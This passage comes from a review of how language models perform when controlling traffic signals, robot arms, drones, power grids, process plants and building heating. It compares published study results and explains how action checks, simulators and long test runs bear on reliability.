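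By the second encounter, the event is no longer new, and the software can retrieve the model's earlier answer and the verifier's comments on it. The improvement therefore shows that the system can learn from a repeated incident. The verifier also starts with the rule that a lane's capacity should rise when the lane gets priority, which is a large hint for the ambulance task. Its comments helped here, but it is also a language model and could approve a wrong answer, which the software would then save as a precedent.

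Neither measure includes the effect on everyone else. A controller that held a permanent green on the ambulances' route would score zero delay, and one that never stopped the pedestrians' phase would score 100%. The study also has no simple baseline that gives an approaching ambulance a green light or extends the green for slow walkers. A short program could do both, since the incident report includes the event and its location.

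### Cameras above a trained controller

A model can't respond to an incident until someone or something detects it. *ReasonLight* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated camera images for detection. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, describes what the images show on each road, and a language model briefly describes the sensor readings. Another call to a language model then compares both descriptions with the signal phase proposed by a trained reinforcement-learning controller, and keeps or changes that phase.

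The trained controller makes a proposal for every decision. If the language model's answer is unreadable or names a phase that the signal can't show at that moment, the system retries a limited number of times and then uses the trained controller's proposal. This check doesn't test whether an available phase is a sensible choice, so it would accept a green light for a blocked road.

Pang and colleagues trained the controller only on routine traffic and then added emergency vehicles. They simulated two intersections, a crossing in Hong Kong and a T-junction in Massy, France. The table gives average waiting times in seconds.

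| Controller | Hong Kong, emergency | Hong Kong, other vehicles | Massy, emergency | Massy, other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-pressure | 8.83 | 13.33 | 22.40 | 15.25 |
| UniTSA, another trained controller | 5.17 | 10.29 | 9.81 | 10.91 |
| ReasonLight's trained controller alone | 13.22 | 11.51 | 12.27 | 10.77 |
| Vision-language model alone | 5.86 | 17.62 | 3.52 | 18.25 |
| ReasonLight | 1.50 | 12.73 | 2.53 | 12.93 |

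In Hong Kong, ReasonLight cut the wait for emergency vehicles by 89% compared with its own trained controller, but that controller was a weak baseline. Emergency vehicles waited less than half as long under UniTSA, which also gave them no special treatment, and ReasonLight cut the wait by 71% compared with UniTSA. The spread in ReasonLight's result was larger than the average (1.50 ± 1.81 seconds), so some emergency vehicles or runs probably did much worse.

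The improvement meant that other vehicles waited 11% longer in Hong Kong and 20% longer in Massy than under the trained controller alone. This is a modest delay if it gets an ambulance through. When the vision-language model chose every phase, waits for other vehicles rose by more than half at both intersections. Leaving routine traffic to the trained controller therefore kept the added delay much smaller.

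The events that Pang and colleagues call unseen were new to the trained controller, but the decision guidelines in the language model's prompt covered both kinds, with instructions to give priority to emergency vehicles and avoid blocked movements. To measure the effect of the guidelines, Pang and colleagues removed parts of the prompt in the Hong Kong tests.

| Version | Emergency wait (s) | Other vehicles' wait (s) |
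|---|---|---|
| Trained controller alone | 13.22 | 11.51 |
| With a language model, but no guidelines or reasoning steps | 11.33 | 19.92 |
| With guidelines | 4.67 | 16.12 |
| With guidelines and reasoning steps | 1.50 | 12.73 |

Without the guidelines or reasoning steps, the language model barely helped emergency vehicles and made everyone else wait 73% longer. The camera descriptions included the ambulance, and the model had presumably already learned that ambulances are urgent. The written priorities and reasoning steps helped it use that information to make better choices, much as the longer prompt probably did in *Virtual Traffic Police*.

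The second event was a barrier that blocked one approach in Hong Kong for 50 seconds, so vehicles there couldn't move even on green. The trained controller detected the growing queue but not the barrier. Pang and colleagues suggest that it kept giving that approach green lights to clear the queue, as the queue rule did in the crash example. Vehicles waited an average of 20.5 seconds with the trained controller and 16.7 with ReasonLight. An earlier camera-based system, VLMLight, did little better than the trained controller, at 20.2 seconds, perhaps because it had to work out from images alone which phase served the blocked road.

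These results come from clear, simulated images and one short closure. Each decision took about four seconds, which is fast enough for most phase changes but slow if a vehicle appears just before one.

### When the readings themselves are wrong

A failed sensor can be harder to handle than a closed lane, because the controller receives false traffic counts. Suppose the sensors in the example intersection's left-turn lanes fail and report zero vehicles instead of seven. The queue rule then picks the east-west through phase, which has five vehicles waiting. The left-turn queue keeps growing, but its reading stays at zero, so the controller gets no feedback that would correct the mistake. If a sensor instead gets stuck at a high number, its lane will keep getting unnecessary green lights.

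LightGPT's prompt contains only the current vehicle counts, so it can't notice, as a person might, that a sensor has reported no vehicles using a busy turn for ten minutes. Adding recent readings to the prompt would give a model a chance to spot the fault, and an ordinary program could check for readings that never change.

The ReasonLight system uses both cameras and road sensors, so the cameras might reveal a queue that a sensor has missed. However, Pang and colleagues didn't test it with failed sensors, and they note that the vision-language model sometimes miscounts vehicles. If the cameras and sensors disagreed, the system would need a way to choose between them. Switching to the trained controller wouldn't solve the problem, because that controller also uses the road sensors.

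*Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2025) criticises tests of trained controllers for assuming stable traffic with no incidents, sensor errors or drivers changing their routes. It cites an exception from 2019, in which Rodrigues and Azevedo simulated sensor failures at a single intersection. They made the controller more resilient by using historical traffic patterns, combining readings, and randomly dropping information during training.

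*DGLight* describes two language-model systems from 2024 that also address faulty data. LLM-Assisted Light gives a language model access to traffic-control tools and is meant to keep working during sensor outages. In iLLM-TSC, a language model reviews a trained controller's choice when some data fail to arrive. Like ReasonLight, both combine a language model with conventional methods.

### Does fine-tuning narrow what a model can handle?

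Fine-tuning could make a model worse at handling new events by teaching it to treat every prompt like those in its training data. LightGPT learned from prompts that all had the same layout, paired with answers that mostly favour long queues. If an engineer added a sentence about a closed lane, the fine-tuned model might ignore it even if the original model would have used it. The transfer tests can't detect this because they use the same prompt layout in every city.

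A direct test would give the original and fine-tuned models the same sentence and compare how often each avoids the closed lane. The original model would need to be able to control ordinary traffic already. Llama2-13B performed so poorly before fine-tuning that its response to a closed lane would be hard to interpret.

Results from other systems are mixed. In Li and colleagues' tests, emergency vehicles waited much less under the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B than under the original model. Four of the five models that Xia fine-tuned for a factory got better at handling exceptions, while the fifth scored lower. The training data in both studies may have included events like those in the tests. If so, the improvements show that fine-tuning can teach a model about particular events, but not how it affects the model's response to events absent from the data.

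The training method may matter too. In imitation fine-tuning, a model learns the teacher's answers to situations the teacher encountered. With reinforcement learning, it can also learn from situations its own mistakes create, but only under the rules of its simulator. The traffic results don't show which method works better when conditions change. Lai and colleagues report the effect of each training stage only for Hangzhou 1, and the transfer tests use the finished model. *DGLight* doesn't separate the two methods either, because it adds reinforcement learning to a model already trained by imitation.

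A clearer comparison would train two copies of the same model, one with each method, and then change a rule of the road, for example by switching to driving on the left. LightGPT's intersections always allow right turns, which is reasonable in China and the United States, but a right turn crosses oncoming traffic where people drive on the left. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that other countries' road rules may require adjustments. An engineer would first have to revise the list of safe phases. The experiment would then show whether each copy follows the new descriptions or keeps choosing as it did under the old rules.

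## Whether newer general models control well without training

Many of the failures described so far came from small or old models. In 2023, GPT-4 controlled traffic far better than smaller models did, and later models are more capable. Larger models with more general training may learn to control physical systems without fine-tuning, so engineers might only have to wait for them. Most of the evidence on this question from late 2026 comes from robots.

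### The argument from scale

The argument is known in AI research as the Bitter Lesson, after a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton held that general methods with more computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise. Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, tested nine general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on a real two-armed robot. The six tasks included stacking bowls and capping a pen. At each step the model receives three camera images and outputs a position, an angle and an opening for each gripper. Software then calculates the joint angles, a step called inverse kinematics.

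The best average score doubled every 53.9 days between July and October 2026, when Gemini 4 Argon reached 48.4%. This trend can't last much longer, because one more doubling would bring the score to about 97%. It is also based on about three months of releases.

The scores include credit for unfinished tasks. A model that puts one of three objects into a safe gets 25% and keeps the credit even if the object later falls out. Models completed whole tasks much less often than one might guess from the average scores, partly because they had only 40 actions per trial. Most kept making progress until they ran out of actions or made a mistake they couldn't undo, such as knocking an object off the table.

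Newer models were better at checking their own work. One task was to stack bowls with walls so thin that the gripper's reading was the same whether it held a bowl or nothing. The stronger models lifted the gripper to check whether it held a bowl, while the weaker ones often let go of a bowl they already held. All five stronger models stacked the bowls in at least 70% of trials, and none of the four weaker ones did so in more than 25%.

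*VIA* (2026) also found large gains from better models. Three successively stronger OpenAI models, controlling a robot through a visual interface, succeeded in 38%, 73% and 100% of trials. The strongest was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

But performance also depends on the interface between the model and the robot. In *Embo-Harness* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 43.3% of trials when software calculated the joint angles, and in 20.0% when the model set the joints itself. Anthropic reports that new models improve most consistently with high-level interfaces, and that some are no better than their predecessors at direct low-level control. A model may therefore need no training for a robot but still depend on software that engineers wrote for it.

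### A general model against the specialists

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, tested GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated robot tasks, without training it for the job. It had a higher average success rate than all 40 specialized models on the public leaderboard, even though such models learn from recordings of robots at work. In traffic control, by contrast, networks trained for the task beat most untrained language models. The table compares GPT-6 Astra with DM0.5, the best of the specialized robot models.

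| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization to varied scenes | 30.50% | 10.95% |
| Precision | 4.00% | 16.75% |
| Long sequences of steps | 8.25% | 19.50% |
| Memory | 38.67% | 47.44% |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.00% | 2.08% |
| Average | 22.48% | 19.34% |

Astra leads on only two of the five task types. Without the open-ended tasks, its average would be 20.4% and DM0.5's would be 23.7%. The gaps are even larger on single tasks. Astra solved equations with blocks in 40% of trials, while no specialist ever did. On a task based on the tile game mahjong, the best specialist succeeded in 90% of trials and Astra in none, although Astra picked the right tile in at least one trial.

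The comparison between Astra and the specialists isn't quite equal, because Zhang and colleagues gave Astra a written description of each task and its scoring but did not rerun the specialists with that text. But they gave the same description to two other general models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-Flash, which succeeded in only 0.88% and 1.92% of trials. The jump from GPT-5.5 to Astra supports the view that newer models can gain control skills quickly, but it doesn't show whether size, training data or something else produced the gain.

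*AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) compared a general model, Astra, with two specialists, π0.5 and InternW0-Δ, under the same zero-shot rule. Astra did much better than both. In a further comparison, it beat π0.5 in all five groups of tasks and completed every task that π0.5 completed.

An engineer can use this zero-shot comparison to choose which model to try first on a job with no training data. It doesn't show which would be best after a few weeks of preparation, because developers normally fine-tune a model like π0.5 for each new robot and task, and the zero-shot rule doesn't allow that. A fairer test for a factory would fine-tune the specialist model on the factory's own task before comparing it with the general model.

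### Half of the successes include a mistake

Du and colleagues also examined Astra's individual actions. They collected 2,734 episodes in which it controlled robots on 12 benchmarks, with success rates ranging from 7% on one benchmark to 98% on two others. With each command, Astra had to write a short note stating the command's intended effect, such as closing the gripper around a block. A critic then compared the note with camera images from before and after the action. Unlike the critics used to train the traffic models, this one is a language model that judges past actions. Writing the notes did not change Astra's success rate on the 76 tasks it also attempted without them; it completed 42 either way.

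Of the successful episodes, 49.8% contained at least one failed action. Across all episodes, Astra recovered from 57.7% of its failed actions by the end of the episode, for example by opening the gripper and trying again. A recovery counts even if the episode later fails for another reason.

| Failed actions in the episode | Success rate, all episodes | Success rate, each benchmark weighted equally |
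|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | 85.7% |
| One or two | 40.3% | 72.0% |
| Three or more | 13.3% | 48.5% |

The middle column mostly reflects RoboDojo, which supplied 2,100 of the episodes. The table also doesn't show how much a single failed action lowers the chance of success, because hard tasks probably cause both more failed actions and fewer successes.

The next table covers all but four of the 12,163 failed actions that Du and colleagues followed to the end of an episode. The cause of those four was unclear.

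| Type of failure | Share of failures | Recovered by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp: the gripper misses or loses the object | 53.6% | 63.7% |
| Interference: the arm hits or moves something else | 22.3% | 59.1% |
| Alignment: a held object or tool misses its target | 15.7% | 35.7% |
| Incomplete motion | 5.8% | 68.2% |
| Effect: a tool touches its target but changes nothing | 2.4% | 29.6% |
| Choice: the action contradicts the model's own note | 0.2% | 18 of 21 |

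Most grasps fail as the gripper closes, usually because it is slightly too high or too far to one side. When parts have to fit tightly, alignment becomes the main problem, and it caused 75% and 86% of failures on the two benchmarks that included such work. More attempts don't help much with alignment failures, since recovery hardly improves after 30 further actions.

The 0.2% figure bears on the knowing-doing gap because it shows that Astra almost never pressed a different key from the one it had last written that it would press. However, the category leaves out wrong plans. If the task calls for key 3 and the model writes that it will press key 7 and does so, the action counts as a success. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often Astra chose the right object for the task. In the slot-machine game that Schmied and colleagues printed, the model's actions also seldom contradicted its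 latest written intention.

In 9.5% of the grasp failures, Astra kept lifting or carrying with an empty gripper, even though it received new camera images after every action. This resembles the cockpit models' failure to act on a warning light.

### When the model judges its own actions

The critic in this study was GPT-6 Astra itself, so its judgments might have been lenient. Du and colleagues had people label 400 of the actions. Astra's labels matched the people's first labels on 79% of outcomes and, for the failed actions, on 81% of the failure types. The published percentages imply the following counts.

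| | People said it succeeded | People said it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Astra said it succeeded | 72 | 19 |
| Astra said it failed | 64 | 245 |

Astra passed 19 (7%) of the 264 actions that people had marked as failures. Claude Fable 5.2, a model from a different company, passed 28% of them. Astra was more often too strict, and some of the failures it recovered from may not have been actual failures.

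The same table could also mean that the analysis missed more failures than it counted. The sample comes from a set with three failures for every success, while most actions in the full data are successes. People disagreed with 19 of the 91 actions that Astra passed (21%). If that share held for the roughly 81,000 RoboDojo actions that Astra passed, the analysis would have missed about 17,000 failures, compared with the roughly 10,000 it counted.

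The true number is probably lower. When the annotators reviewed the disagreements, they accepted Astra's answer in most cases, which raised agreement above 90%. But they had already seen its answer, so their second opinion was less independent. The recovery rates are best treated as rough estimates. The success rates for whole episodes are more reliable because each benchmark scored them separately.

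### Second attempts and slow decisions

A robot that misses a block can usually try again. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, the robot has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. But a retry can't cancel a safety violation in Yuan and colleagues' cockpit simulation. On a power grid, disconnecting the wrong line may overload others before the operator can reconnect it.

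Robots can't always try again either. When Zhang and colleagues moved from simulation to real arms, Astra repeatedly gave unsafe commands, some of which damaged the equipment. They stopped the tests early, and nobody was hurt. Leet and colleagues completed their trials on real arms, but their software limited how far an arm could move in one action.

Decision speed also matters. In the tests by Du and colleagues, Astra took a median of 31.9 seconds to decide on its next action, compared with 0.11 seconds for π0.5. A robot arm over a table can usually wait half a minute, but Gemini 4 Argon sometimes took so long to decide with an arm stretched out that the arm overheated and the trial ended. If Astra were equally slow at controlling a traffic signal that needs a decision every 35 seconds, it would have little time to spare.

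### Drones that never arrive

Results from drone missions in July 2026 are less favourable, though they predate GPT-6 Astra. In *Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents*, Navaratnarajah, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models missions such as reading a car's license plate or dropping a package next to a tent. The models flew a simulated drone by choosing a direction and distance at each step. They normally had 20 steps, or 50 for patrols.

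The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 34.8% of the missions. People completed 84.4% with a keyboard and 70.0% when limited to the same images and text commands as the models, so the awkward interface explains only a small part of the gap, although just two people tried it.

Larger models were often better, but not always. Within the Qwen 3.5 family, success rose from 0% for a model with 2 billion weights to 10% for one with 27 billion, but the newer Qwen 3.6 model of that size reached only 5.6%. Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, and GPT-5.4 completed only 2%, compared with 26.7% for Gemma-4-31B. With 30 missions and three runs each, small differences could be due to chance.

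Navaratnarajah and colleagues sorted the failures of two models by simple rules:

| Main cause of failure | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Drift and oscillation | 36.6% | 6.7% |
| Reached the area but did not finish the job | 15.9% | 28.9% |
| Wrong final position or angle | 8.5% | 24.4% |
| Stopped too early | 7.3% | 14.4% |
| Repeated collisions | 7.3% | 8.9% |

The columns add up to only 76% and 83%, so the breakdown is incomplete, but the two models still differ clearly. GPT-5.4 mostly ran out of steps before settling on the target, while Gemini 3 Flash more often got close and then failed to complete the mission.

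Drift is a typical closed-loop failure, because it can come from an error that would hardly matter in a single decision. Suppose a drone starts 10 metres to the right of its proper position, and every move takes it another 2 metres to the right because the model misjudges its heading. Let e be the distance from the proper position and k the share of it that the model tries to correct at each step:

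new e = (1 − k) × e + 2

| Share corrected (k) | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 12 m | 14 m | 16 m | 50 m |
| 0.5 (half) | 7 m | 5.5 m | 4.75 m | 4 m |
| 2 (twice as much as needed) | −8 m | 10 m | −8 m | 10 m |

An inspection mission requires the drone to finish within 5 metres of the right place. The drone drifts away if it doesn't correct its errors, and swings from side to side if it corrects too much. With moderate correction, it finishes close enough despite making the same 2-metre error on every move. A model can therefore succeed with imperfect estimates if it detects the remaining error and corrects it moderately. If the target leaves the camera's view, the model can't detect the error and so can't correct it.

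This may be why a test on single images predicted mission success poorly. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best of the 22 models at estimating distance from a single image but completed only 3.3% of missions.

Zhang and colleagues directly tested whether GPT-6 Astra could correct errors, using eight versions of a task it had already solved. When they added a random error averaging 10 centimetres to every movement, it succeeded in three of the eight. When they reversed the robot's coordinate directions without telling it, it succeeded in four, and in one of those runs it wrote that forward and back seemed to be reversed. Astra can therefore sometimes adapt to a fault that nobody has described to it, but it failed in at least half of the runs with each fault.

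### Grids, buildings and industrial plants

None of these robot and drone tests covers a power grid, a building or an industrial process, and the results may not carry over. Astra's advantage over specialized robot models came mostly from tasks with open-ended instructions and varied scenes. A grid operator's task changes less from day to day, and it demands the precision that Astra lacked with robot arms. On the other hand, a grid controller receives its measurements as numbers instead of having to judge depth from a photograph, and it can name a line or a valve exactly, so the failures that dominate in robotics might largely disappear.

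Shen and colleagues' grid benchmark doesn't settle this either, because it tested older models that wrote code for a solver. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Astra on robot tasks shows how quickly such a result can go out of date. Running Astra on the simulated grid that Chehade and Zhu used would be more informative, if the prompt included the demand and line limits that theirs left out. The test should also run the conventional solver on the same scenarios and score Astra on its first action.

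## Checking actions and proving reliability

Engineers can also design a system so that a wrong answer from the model does little damage. They can restrict the model's choices, test each action before it takes effect, leave fast adjustments to a conventional controller, or use the model only to help train another controller. Each method prevents some mistakes but not others.

| Arrangement | What takes effect | What it blocks | What can still go wrong |
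|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted action set | Any action on the list | Unlisted actions and unreadable answers | A permitted action is wrong for the situation |
| Test in a simulator or solver | Any action that stays within the limits in simulation | Actions that break a limit in simulation | The simulator is wrong, no limit covers the harm, or the answer comes too late |
| Conventional controller beneath the model | Targets within a permitted range | Direct commands to valves and pumps | The controller follows a bad target |
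| Model used only in training | The trained controller's actions | All live output from the language model | The trained controller makes its own mistakes |

An action check also has to be able to block the model's actions before they reach the equipment. The verifier in *Virtual Traffic Police* could not do this, because the controller used the new weights whether or not the verifier approved them.

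### Limiting what the model can choose

The simplest protection is a program that rejects any answer not on a list of permitted actions, without assessing the situation. The traffic models chose from a list of safe signal phases, and Chehade and Zhu's grid model had to answer in a fixed grammar. Neither restriction helps when a permitted action is the wrong one, such as a green light for a lane blocked by a crash.

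A test on a simulated mixing plant, where pumps and valves move liquid between four tanks, shows what a tighter list could prevent. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, keep the plant running through equipment faults. One call to the model picks the next stage of the process, and a second picks the equipment to switch on.

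When the main pump was degraded, GPT-4o-mini always switched on the equipment the stage needed, but it often switched on the main pump too. Of the 184 items it activated, 71 should have stayed off. A database that supplied text for the prompt already listed the right equipment for each stage, so a program could have rejected any other equipment or looked up the right equipment without the model. Vyas and colleagues recommend limiting the second call to the equipment the chosen stage permits.

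### Trying a plan on a copy of the grid

A simulator can reject actions that a list would permit. *Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) used one to check a language model's plans for a power grid in simulated emergencies, where voltages were out of range, lines were overloaded, or part of the grid had lost its supply. One scenario had 29 violations at once. The model could operate switches, add batteries or cut customers' demand, and was prompted to prefer them in that order.

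The software carries out each plan on a copy of the grid and recalculates the voltages and power flows. If no violations remain, it accepts the plan. If the plan does not improve the grid, the software restores the earlier state and requests another plan.

Six models used the same software with the same checks. GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash resolved every scenario, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite resolved 63% and GPT-4.1 nano 44%, so the difference comes from the models. The model still has to find a good plan, because a check can only reject bad ones, and in the failed runs the grid still had violations. Rejecting an action is safe only if the system can safely stay in its current state.

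The results don't show how much the check added, because every run used it. Even a program that proposed random permitted actions might resolve some violations if the software kept only the improvements. Running the four best models without the check would show how often their first plan did harm. Zhang and colleagues also claim an advantage over traditional methods that fix violations one at a time, but they did not run such a method on the same scenarios.

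The check can also accept plans that an operator wouldn't want. A plan that cuts more demand than necessary may still keep every voltage and line within its limits. A plan may also pass by adding batteries, since the simulator lets the model put them anywhere, but a real operator could rarely install one during an emergency.

### Recovering from faults in a process plant

Vyas and colleagues tested every proposal in a simulator before it took effect. They used fixed rules to check that the plant reached an acceptable state, stayed within its limits, recovered in time and didn't move its equipment too fast. If a proposal failed, the model received the reason and tried again. If none passed within the time or attempt limit, a safety system took over.

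Besides the tanks, they simulated a chemical reactor with a cooling jacket. Their published percentages imply the following results for GPT-4o-mini, with ten runs for each fault.

| Fault | Succeeded without correction | Succeeded after correction | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks: degraded pump | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Tanks: faulty sensor | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Reactor: fouled cooling surfaces | 8 | 1 | 1 |
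| Reactor: cooling valve stuck almost closed | 4 | 0 | 6 |

The first column of results shows the runs in which the model succeeded on its own, and the second shows those in which it needed feedback from the check. After feedback, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in four runs with the degraded pump but in none with the stuck valve, where it kept proposing settings that failed in simulation. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all ten runs with the stuck valve, typically after the check had rejected about two proposals, and needed no corrections on the tanks.

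Vyas and colleagues count a reactor run as a failure if the safety system had to take over, even if the plant kept running. This is a fair way to score the model, because otherwise the safety system's successes would count as the model's. An operator would also want a separate figure for how often the complete system kept the plant safe.

The simulator can test an action only against faults that engineers have modelled. Monitoring software must first identify the fault correctly, and the tests assumed that it had. The plant was also simulated, so the tests don't show what happens when the simulator and a real plant disagree.

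The method is also slow. The model answered in two to three seconds, but a complete reactor run averaged 43 seconds with GPT-4o-mini and 52 with GPT-4.1-mini. If conditions change while the software checks a proposal, the approval may be out of date. In a slow process, repeating the simulation with the latest readings just before acting would reduce this risk. Vyas and colleagues rule out their method for equipment that needs a response within milliseconds.

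### A conventional controller beneath the model

In the reactor, three PID controllers adjust the inflow, liquid level and temperature. The model changes only their targets and never moves a valve itself. A PID controller bases each correction on the present error, the accumulated past error and the rate at which the error is changing. The controllers act between the model's decisions and keep working if the model is slow or unavailable.

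In one run, fouling reduced the reactor's ability to lose heat. The temperature controller opened the coolant valve towards its limit, but the temperature still rose past the safety threshold. The model then lowered the target for the inflow, so the reaction produced less heat. The temperature recovered, but production fell. The temperature controller couldn't have lowered the inflow because it controls only the coolant. A short program could also lower the inflow whenever the coolant valve stays fully open, but the study doesn't include one as a baseline.

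This arrangement keeps malformed commands from reaching the valves, but the PID controllers will still follow a bad target. If the model cut the inflow to nearly zero, the reactor might stay within every temperature limit but produce almost nothing.

*Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar division of work for heating and cooling. A physics-based controller makes the decisions, and the language model explains them and suggests slow adjustments. In one study the paper reviews, a language-model system for a hospital's cooling plant saved 1.9% more energy than an expert's policy. That study's researchers called it a field study but ran it in a simulator based on the plant. A model may have little left to improve when the existing policy is already good.

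### A check that already contains the answer

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction*, trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights to control the temperature of a simulated room. At each step, the model chooses normal or strong heating, normal or strong cooling, or neither. A validator works out the right choice from a short list of rules, such as heating the room when it is below the target range. If the model chose differently, a second model gives it a hint and it tries again. If its last attempt still differs, the software uses the rule's choice.

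In the published algorithm, therefore, the rule's choice always takes effect, whether or not the model's choice matches it. An engineer could remove the model and get the same temperatures without the average wait of 3.8 seconds per decision.

The accuracy figures measure how well the model learned the rules, so they aren't evidence that it improves control. With hints, the model matched the rules in 39.5% of steps before training and 91.5% afterwards. This is useful progress towards a small model that could run without the rules. Wang and colleagues plan to replace the rules with a predictive simulator.

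In another test, Wang and colleagues changed the label for the power levels in the prompt. The model's agreement with the rules fell to 74.1%, while the temperature stayed in range 95% of the time. They conclude that the model's choices still worked when they differed from the rules. But if the software applied the rules' choices, as the algorithm specifies, the 95% measures how well the rules performed, not the model.

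A check based on a rule also can't find a fault in the rule. Apart from random noise, the simulated room follows this equation:

C × dT/dt = UA × (T_out − T) + a

Here T is the room temperature, T_out is the outdoor temperature, C is the heat capacity and a is the heating power. UA, the rate of heat loss per degree, is 0.5. Strong heating has a power of 10, so it can keep the room at most 10 / 0.5 = 20°C warmer than outdoors. The random tests included targets as high as 40°C and outdoor temperatures as low as −20°C. If a test combined these extremes, the room would settle no higher than 0°C, but the validator would still approve every step.

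Some of the printed examples have the opposite problem. Their target range is 23 to 27°C and the outdoor temperature is 22 or 28°C, so even a room with no heating or cooling would eventually settle within one degree of the range.

### Using the model only during training

An engineer can keep the language model away from the live system by using it only to help train another controller. In *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a neural network that reroutes power by changing the connections between lines. Every 200 training steps, a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B, reviewed some of the neural network's decisions that had earned a low reward. For each one, it read which lines were overloaded, which voltages were abnormal and what action the neural network had taken, then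 proposed a different action.

The simulator runs the proposal from the same grid state, and the software stores the result beside the original decision for the network to learn from. A wrong proposal does little harm because the simulator, not the language model, determines its outcome. After training, the network runs without the language model, so the language model's slow answers don't matter. However, training took about 35 hours instead of 5.

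The next table shows the results on a simulated grid with 118 junctions, where a test could last up to a week. The methods differ in the guidance the network received during training. The safety critic estimates future overloads and voltage violations instead of reward.

| Guidance during training | Average time before collapse (hours) | Steps with an overloaded line | Steps with a voltage violation |
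|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 1.03% | 4.34% |
| Physics-based program | 5.8 | 0.94% | 4.98% |
| Language model without safety information | 15.8 | 0.85% | 6.79% |
| The same, plus a safety critic | 22.6 | 0.49% | 3.11% |
| Language model with safety information, plus a safety critic | 29.8 | 0.42% | 1.73% |

The physics-based program is the closest substitute for the language model. It tries a few plausible corrections in the simulator and keeps the one that best relieves the overload. The grid lasted about five times as long with the language model's guidance. But the program did worse than no guidance, so a better program might close part of the gap.

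On a smaller grid with 36 junctions, the program had overloads in fewer steps than the complete method (0.45% against 0.82%). The survival times on that grid are doubtful, because the reported average for the complete method is 1,028 steps, while Zhang and colleagues describe the test episodes as 864 steps long.

This design doesn't check the trained network's actions once it is in use. Training penalises violations but doesn't prevent them. Even with the best network in control, the larger grid collapsed after an average of 30 hours, and the violation percentages cover only the time before the collapse.

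### How many clean decisions it takes

A good result over a few dozen runs says little about rare failures. Suppose a controller fails with probability p at each decision, and the decisions are independent. The chance of seeing n decisions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean test, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. An intersection with a decision every 35 seconds makes about 2,470 decisions a day.

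| Test without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50 runs, as GPT-4.1-mini completed on the faulty tanks | About 1 in 17 |
| 300 decisions | About 1 in 100 |
| 30,000 decisions, or 12 days at one intersection | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 2.7 million decisions, or 3 years at one intersection | About 1 in 900,000 |

If one failure occurs, the engineer needs about 47,000 decisions instead of 30,000 to show a rate below 1 in 10,000. Even that rate may be too high, because it would allow a harmful decision every four days at one intersection, or about 250 a day in a city with 1,000 intersections. A rate of 1 in 900,000 would allow about one a year at each intersection.

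A city with 1,000 intersections could collect 2.7 million decisions in little more than a day, but they wouldn't be independent, because the same model would be running everywhere, in the same weather and rush hours. Consecutive decisions at one intersection are also very similar. If an hour of traffic across the whole city counted as one independent trial, 30,000 trials would take 3.4 years.

The evidence also applies only to the model version tested. Neubauer and colleagues warn that companies can update hosted models without telling users, and that error-free decisions made before an update may no longer count as evidence of reliability.

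An action check can reduce the number of trials needed to prove reliability. If the model proposes a harmful action in 1 of 100 decisions and the check misses 1 in 100 harmful actions, only 1 decision in 10,000 causes harm. Engineers could test each rate with about 300 trials without a failure, planting harmful actions to test the check. The two rates can be multiplied only if the check is no more likely to fail when the model does. A fault missing from both the prompt and the simulator could make the model and the check fail together. None of the four systems above comes with a measured rate at which its check approves harmful actions.

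### Why ordinary days test so little

Suppose a sensor fault happens once a year at an intersection, and the controller always handles it badly. A 12-day test has about a 97% chance of missing the fault, so the controller would probably make 30,000 decisions without an error and pass.

Suppose a certain kind of fault occurs about once a year at an intersection. To show with 95% confidence that a language model controlling the signals mishandles fewer than 1 in 100 of these faults, engineers would need to see it handle about 300 without a failure, which would take about 300 years at that intersection. Engineers therefore have to stage rare events, usually in a simulator, and the result depends on whether the staged events resemble real ones.

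The choice of test days can also hide failures. Zhang, Shen and colleagues compared their trained network with an uncontrolled grid across all twelve months, and violations were close to zero on most days. But they took the days from the weeks when the trained network had performed best, so the results can't show how it would perform in a bad week.

### Seven and a half weeks in an office

Evidence from real buildings is scarce. Neubauer and colleagues reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies of language models for heating, ventilation and air conditioning, published between 2023 and March 2026. They judged none ready for use, three suitable for near-term trials, and 63 suitable only for research. Of the 15 studies on control, 12 used only simulation. Four of the 66 reached the pilot stage, and two of those describe the same office trial.

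That trial, Office-in-the-Loop, is the strongest evidence for control in a real building. A vision-language model received sensor readings, overhead heat maps and comments from people in the office, and set targets for heating and cooling. The trial ran for two periods totalling about seven and a half weeks. The reported energy saving was 47.9% in the condition that used only the language model. People remained in the loop, and the system had no safety-critical role.

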